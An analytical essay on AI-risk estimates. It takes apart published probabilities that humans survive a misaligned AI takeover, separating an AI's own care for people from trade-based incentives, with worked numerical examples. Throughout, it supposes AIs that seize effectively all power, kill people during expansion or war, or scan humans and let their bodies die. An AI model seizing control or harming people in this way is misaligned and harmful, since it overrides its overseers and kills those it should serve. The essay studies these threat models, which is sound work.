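The 2023 commenter who thought that relying on aliens meant giving up also objected that such hopes hardly depend on what people do now. The objection is largely true of rescue by aliens and less true of a promise made by people who may later control galaxies. It is not true of direct care, which developers can try to train. Alignment work could matter even to someone very optimistic about trade. Another commenter thought it plausible that, if acausal trade works well enough, the universe would end up much the same whether humans or an AI won, but alignment work would still affect the total resources on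 the human side, and so how much humans could get in the trade.

### When it is fair to combine the motives

If the only question is whether humans will be alive, the AI's reasons for sparing them can be added together, provided that they all favour the same outcome. Christiano took this view in the later 2023 discussion. He thought the line between kindness, common-sense morality and decision theory mattered little for his purposes, except to avoid counting one reason twice. He was arguing that death after a takeover is far from certain, and any mixture of reasons supports that if it outweighs what the AI would give up by sparing humans.

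Soares could ignore the differences between the motives for the opposite reason. He said that whether people got some small, strange future or none at all didn't matter much compared with securing the rest of the universe for a wonderful future. None of the motives discussed here would give humans more than a tiny part of the universe, so someone who cares only about who controls the galaxies doesn't need to distinguish between them.

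Two motives that are each too weak to make an AI spare humans may be strong enough together. A pessimist therefore can't conclude that humans will die by showing separately that the AI's concern for them is too weak and that the reward from distant agents is too small. The sum will probably decide the matter only rarely, though. Estimates of each motive range over many orders of magnitude, so one is likely to be far larger than the other, and adding the smaller one changes little.

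Adding the two motives together gives the wrong prediction when they favour different outcomes. Suppose an AI would lose 15 trillionths of its resources by keeping people alive in shelters, and one trillionth by scanning them and using the Earth. It cares enough to give up 10 trillionths for living people, but nothing for scans. A buyer offers it another 10 trillionths for either living people or scans. The two motives total 20 trillionths, more than the 15 it would lose by sheltering people, so the sum predicts that people will live. But sheltering them leaves the AI only 5 trillionths better off, while scanning them leaves it 9 better off. It scans everyone and lets their bodies die, because the buyer's offer gives it no reason to prefer living people to scans.

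## How probability estimates go wrong when the motives are pooled

Most published estimates of whether people would survive an AI takeover combine all the AI's possible reasons for sparing them into one number. If you stop believing in one reason, you can't tell how far the number should fall. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is the most detailed, and he later gave separate figures for the two motives, so we can check how the figures relate.

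### Greenblatt's calculation

All the figures in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research are conditional on a takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes cases where the AIs gained that power through deals with humans that they largely kept. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

He starts with the deaths that the AI's industrial expansion would cause. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. This one figure covers the AI's own preferences, acausal trade, ECL, simulations and ordinary trade with aliens. He then gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs or never gets round to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

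0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%.

Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive that would make the AI give up more than a thousandth of its resources. A motive that strong would probably overcome impatience or a race, so he cuts the 20% to 15%. The chance that nothing protects people from the expansion is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That is his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and it includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

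If the expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing them all. An AI that actively wants something lethal for humans adds a 4% chance of extinction. If these three causes are independent, the total chance of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%,

and simply adding them gives 24%. Greenblatt says about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of humanity that dies is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

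A small motive matters only in the first part of this calculation, because an AI wouldn't accept a noticeably lower chance of winning to satisfy it. One commenter expected far more deaths than Greenblatt did because an AI might start a nuclear war as the quickest way to take power. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Someone could fully accept Greenblatt's 85% estimate and still agree with the commenter about nuclear war.

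In later forum comments on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt raised his chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" from the same cause at perhaps 25%, which seems to replace his earlier 15%. Lowering the 85% to about 72% would produce the new 35% if the other steps stayed the same. But he said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction, so he may not have lost much confidence in either motive.

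### His separate figures

In the same comments, Greenblatt separately estimated a 35% chance of direct care strong enough for the AI to give up a ten-billionth of its resources, and about a 75% chance that trade, whether causal or acausal, would make giving up that much worthwhile for the AI. The trade estimate is conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody else offering more for a different outcome.

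He was less consistent about direct care than these figures suggest. Elsewhere in the thread, he put it at roughly 50% and said that trade accounted for the rest of his hope. He then added a note that trade was more important but that both were more than 50% likely. The 35% estimate has a definite threshold and the 50% estimate doesn't, which may explain part of the difference. When a commenter asked how much of his hope came from each motive, he replied, "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic? Idk though."

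A commenter suspected that Greenblatt's two estimates both depended on how naturally niceness arises, and that both would fall if he changed his mind about that. Greenblatt agreed that the estimates are correlated. He said that if he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care at all about rescuing other humans and respecting their wish to stay physically alive, he would take that as evidence against both trade and kindness in AIs.

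### Two much lower estimates

The forum commenter who allowed at most 25% for direct care was even more pessimistic about trade. The commenter thought even a 10% chance that trade would let people straightforwardly survive was too high, because buyers might want so many other things. The commenter would have said less than 1% if not for the possibility of having misunderstood the whole problem.

The commenter also thought that Greenblatt's argument confused the probability that the AI cares with the expected value of that chance. Keeping people alive takes so few resources that even a slight chance that the AI cares a little is worth a lot to us in expectation, but that doesn't make the chance more than 50%.

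A reader who commented on the Redwood Research post shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but came to very different numbers, giving 1% to preferences from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% to all trade with aliens. For trade with aliens to work, a fair share of them would have to mind that humans in particular had died, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

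| Who | Direct care | External incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's post | Part of a pooled 85% | Part of the same 85% |
| Greenblatt's comments | 35%, elsewhere about 50% or more | 75%, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody outbids |
| The forum commenter | At most 25%, personally much lower | Less than 10% |
| The reader on Redwood's site | 1% | 1% for other branches, 5 to 10% for aliens |

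Each column mixes estimates of different things. Greenblatt's 75% is the chance that the AI has enough incentive to keep people alive. The forum commenter estimated the chance that trade saves people from anything resembling death, which is lower if buyers would accept stored copies. Soares, replying to Greenblatt on Twitter, doubted that a narrower scenario, in which the AI makes backups of humans and sells them to aliens, was more than 50% likely. Greenblatt could accept both lower figures and still assign a fairly high probability to acausal and causal incentives as a whole.

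Even "direct care" can mean different things. The reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, so it wouldn't kill them for a single star. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion to keep them alive, but a month's delay would put about 25 billion stars out of its reach. Those stars are worth 25 trillion units, about 3,000 times what the people are worth to it, so it would wait only about a quarter of an hour. This AI cares about humans, but far less than the ten-billionth that Greenblatt asks for. An estimate of the chance that an AI "cares a little" therefore means very little without a threshold for how much care counts.

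The reader's main reason for the 1% was that caring about humans in a way they would welcome requires much of alignment to go right, and if it had gone right, the AI wouldn't have taken over. This is a reasonable correction to any estimate based on AIs in general. Suppose that half of all powerful AIs care enough, that those AIs take over 10% of the time, and that the rest take over 30% of the time. Among the AIs that have taken over, the share that care enough is

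(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 25%.

Greenblatt's figures already assume a takeover, so he may have allowed for this. Someone who judged direct care by how kind chatbots seem today would still need to correct for it. The correction wouldn't apply in the same way to external incentives, because an AI's willingness to trade with distant agents doesn't make it less likely to seize power.

The reader's three probabilities are small enough that they hardly overlap, so adding them gives 7 to 12%, nearly the same result as treating them as independent. With figures as high as Greenblatt's, the overlap between the motives matters a great deal. Nearly all of the reader's total comes from external incentives, so if the reader became certain that no AI would ever care about humans, the total would fall by only about one percentage point.

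### Survival and kindness are different events

Older estimates are even harder to break down by motive. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths. Separately, he said he could understand someone putting the chance that an AI cares at all about humans as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

The chance that an AI is kind is different from the chance that people survive. In the 2023 discussion of pseudokindness, one participant worried that readers would expect a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long and pleasant life, which from a selfish point of view might look better than pausing AI and dying of old age. Christiano answered that his 50% for death included AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, conflict during the takeover, and AIs with preferences such as spite. In each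 of these cases, people can die even if an AI is slightly kind, and they can also survive under an AI with no kindness if someone bargains for them.

Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that takes over kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills everyone, or about a 33% chance of extinction. The commenter based this on causal and acausal trade and on a feeling that AIs would cooperate slightly, mostly because of ECL or for moral reasons. A later edit lowered the estimates to perhaps 40% for more than half of people dying and 20% for more than 99%. The edit doesn't show whether the commenter became more hopeful about trade or about the AI's morals, so a reader who trusts only one of these can't tell how much of the improvement to accept.

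Levin's 2026 reply to Greenblatt doesn't separate the motives either. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant of humanity living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer. He says this amounts to about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. You get that number if the takeovers are exactly the first two outcomes and about half of humanity dies in the second:

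(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 89%.

If he calculated it that way, he gives almost no weight to an AI that takes over and spares nearly everyone. He also groups the zoo with extinction, which makes sense for estimating how bad the future would be. But one of the external incentives is a buyer who wants a few live specimens, and his figures don't distinguish that outcome from one where the AI has no motive to spare anyone.

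Levin expects few outcomes in the middle because systems that protect people tend to hold up well and then fail completely. He compares this to airliner accidents. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like a third or a half. This argument is about how takeovers go, so it could be right regardless of how likely AIs are to care about people or to trade for them.

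### What the separate figures add up to

Greenblatt, for example, gives a 35% chance that direct care would be an adequate motive and a 75% chance that trade would be. If the two are independent, the AI would lack both in 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16%, of cases. It would have at least one in the other 84%, which is close to the 85% in his original post.

That match is less reassuring than it looks, because the two figures alone don't determine the total. The total could be anywhere from 75%, if AIs care only in cases where trade would have saved people anyway, to 100%, if they care in every case where trade fails. Assuming independence gives just one value in that range.

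The 84% also leaves out the two conditions on trade. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI cares about acausal trade and a 70% chance that nobody offers more for something else. Each condition sounds likely, but if they are independent, they hold together only about half the time. If trade can save people only when both hold, its 75% falls to 37.5%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.65 × 0.625 ≈ 59%.

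This could underestimate external incentives. An AI that rejects acausal reasoning might still make a simulation bet, or keep people to sell to aliens. But a better offer for some other outcome could outweigh both a faint concern for humans and an offer to spare them. The second condition, which Greenblatt attached only to the 75%, may therefore reduce the 35% too.

Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 59%, while keeping the rest of his calculation the same, raises the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity from about 25% to about 45%.

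### How a common cause changes the total

Greenblatt acknowledges that his estimates are correlated, which a numerical example can also illustrate. Suppose kindness is equally likely to be common or rare among minds. If it is common, an AI has a 60% chance of caring enough about humans and a 95% chance of having an adequate incentive from someone else, because more of the agents who might offer one are kind. If kindness is rare, the chances are 10% and 55%. The averages across the two cases are still 35% and 75%.

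When kindness is common, at least one motive is adequate in 1 − 0.40 × 0.05, or 98%, of cases, compared with 1 − 0.90 × 0.45, or about 60%, when it is rare. The average is 79%, five points below the result for independent motives. The gap arises because the two motives tend to be inadequate in the same worlds, so the second adds less protection than it would if they were independent.

Now suppose you learn that the AI doesn't care about humans. Kindness is then more likely to be rare, and the chance that it is common falls from 50% to

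(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31%.

The chance of an adequate external incentive falls from 75% to 0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.55, or about 67%. The bad news about the AI is therefore only mild evidence against trade. Someone who treated the two motives as a single kind of niceness would have lowered the chance to zero.

The effect is stronger in the other direction. If you learned that nobody would make an adequate offer, the chance of direct care would fall from 35% to 15%. Adequate offers are very likely if kindness is common, so their absence is good evidence that it is rare. But the estimate should fall that far only if the offers are missing because potential payers don't care. If the payers have too few resources, the absence of offers is much weaker evidence about kindness.

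The correlation could even be negative. An AI with messy, human-like values might be more likely both to care about people and to dismiss an argument about distant simulators. An AI with one tidy goal might not care at all but accept any deal that serves the goal. Suppose that half of AIs are messy, with a 60% chance of caring enough and a 55% chance of finding the external incentive adequate, and that the other half are tidy, with chances of 10% and 95%. The averages haven't changed, but at least one motive is adequate in 89% of cases. Learning that an AI doesn't care enough suggests that it is tidy, which raises the chance of an adequate external incentive from 75% to 83%.

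| Illustration | At least one adequate motive | External incentive adequate, once we know the AI doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Independent motives, conditions always hold | 84% | 75% |
| Independent motives, conditions hold half the time | 59% | 38% |
| Kindness common or rare, conditions always hold | 79% | 67% |
| Kindness common or rare, conditions hold half the time | 57% | 34% |
| Messy or tidy AIs, conditions always hold | 89% | 83% |

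In these examples, forgetting the conditions causes a much larger error than assuming independence. The linked inputs are invented, though, and the published ones are hardly more precise. Christiano has said that his probabilities should be treated as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The difference between 79% and 84% is too small to defend at that level of precision. The difference between 84% and 59% is larger than most of those day-to-day changes, and it comes from a sentence that Greenblatt actually wrote.

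A commenter on the Redwood Research post said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and suspected that people should sometimes say they don't know enough to give one. Another commenter suggested asking whether the result would change your strategy if you believed it. Greenblatt thinks it usually wouldn't, and that you should act in much the same way whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. That is a good reason not to argue over a few percentage points, but the separate figures matter more than the total to someone choosing between work on how AIs treat people and work on how AIs reason about distant agents.

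### Shares of an explanation

Greenblatt's "60% trade, 40% intrinsic" is how he divided his hope between the two motives, though it is easy to misread as two probabilities. The figures have to add up to 100% however hopeful he is, so someone who thought people were almost certainly doomed could give the same split.

Multiplying the shares by his 85% doesn't recover the probabilities either. It gives 51% for trade, far below his 75%, and 34% for direct care, which happens to be close to his 35%. The multiplication would work only if the AI never had both motives at once, but with chances of 35% and 75%, there must be at least a 10% chance that it has both.

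To turn the probabilities into shares, you have to decide how to divide the credit when either motive would have been enough. Suppose the conditions on trade hold two-thirds of the time, so that trade is adequate in 50% of cases. If trade and direct care are independent, the AI has only direct care in 17.5% of cases, only trade in 32.5%, and both in 17.5%. Dividing the credit for the last group equally gives 61% to trade and 39% to direct care, almost exactly Greenblatt's split. But the total chance of an adequate motive is then 67.5%, not the 85% you get by adding the two probabilities. Giving trade all the credit for the shared cases would raise its share to 74%, even though the AIs would behave the same way.

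### One discount for two motives

Greenblatt applies his 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough to the pooled 85%, as though the same obstacles stopped both motives equally often. Some obstacles probably do. For example, in an all-out race between AIs, neither a faint preference nor a modest offer would make an AI pause.

Impatience could affect direct care and trade differently. An AI that cares enough to reserve a billionth of its resources for humans won't reserve more just because waiting has become a greater sacrifice. A distant trading partner could offer more, although an impatient AI would value the offer only if the return came soon. An AI might also neglect a tiny preference unrelated to its other work but give proper attention to a large trade. However, direct care is present from the first day, while trade may come too late.

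Obstacles lower the total by different amounts depending on whether they block both motives together and how often they block each one. Leaving the conditions aside, the starting figures of 35% for direct care and 75% for the trade give an 84% chance that at least one motive works. If a single obstacle blocks both motives 20% of the time, that chance falls to 0.8 × 84%, or 67%. If separate obstacles each block one motive 20% of the time, the figures fall to 28% and 60%, and the total to 71%. If direct care fails only 10% of the time but the AI is too slow to work out the trade in half of all cases, the figures fall to 31.5% and 37.5%, and the total to 57%.

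Greenblatt's estimate for stronger motives has the same problem. He gives a 30% chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources, but doesn't say how much of that comes from care and how much from trade. The split matters for deaths during the takeover, because only a strong motive would reduce them and the AI may not yet know of any offer of trade.

### Evidence about only one motive

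Suppose researchers discover that a training method used by every developer removes half of the cases in which an AI would have cared enough about humans to spare them. The discovery gives no evidence about minds in general, so kindness is still equally likely to be common or rare. The chance of direct care falls from 60% to 30% if kindness is common and from 10% to 5% if it is rare, while the chances for trade stay the same. The total chance that humans are spared falls only from 79% to 77%, because trade would have covered most of the lost cases.

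Someone who had kept only the pooled 79% might wrongly halve it to 39%. Leaving it at 79% because trade is still available would also be a mistake, but a much smaller one here. It would be a serious mistake for someone who gives 35% to direct care and almost nothing to trade, because their overall estimate should fall by about half.

Now suppose the researchers discover that kindness is rare among both evolved species and trained AIs. This lowers the probability of direct care to 10% and of trade to 55%, so the total falls to about 60%. Both discoveries could be reported as showing that AIs are less kind than people thought. How far to change the estimate depends on whether the finding is also evidence about the agents who might reward an AI for sparing humans.

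People can misread good news in the same way. Suppose better training raised the chance of direct care from 60% to 80% in one case and from 10% to 20% in the other. The average chance of direct care would rise from 35% to 50%, but the total chance of survival would rise only from 79% to about 82%. People who already believed strongly in trade would have little reason to feel much safer. They might have a better reason to be pleased about how survivors would be treated, which the probability of survival doesn't measure.

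### Two motives that are enough only together

These totals include cases in which at least one motive is enough by itself, but not cases, like the one described earlier, in which the two motives are enough only together.

The number of cases this adds depends on how uncertain the strengths are. Suppose each motive is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of ten orders of magnitude, that the two are independent, and that the price lies well inside the range. Measured in orders of magnitude, the region where only the sum is large enough has an area of

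(π² ÷ 6) ÷ (ln 10)² ≈ 0.31,

out of a total area of 10 × 10. That is about 0.3% of cases. If the range covers only four orders of magnitude, the region makes up about 2%.

Correlation between the two motives could make such cases more common. If the same widespread kindness determined both how much the AI cared and how much others offered, the two motives might more often be close in strength. Even then, sparing humans would have to take more resources than the AI would give up for the stronger motive alone, but no more than it would give up for both. The upper limit is at most twice the lower one, while published guesses about what an AI would give up for humans range from nothing to more than a thousandth of everything it has.
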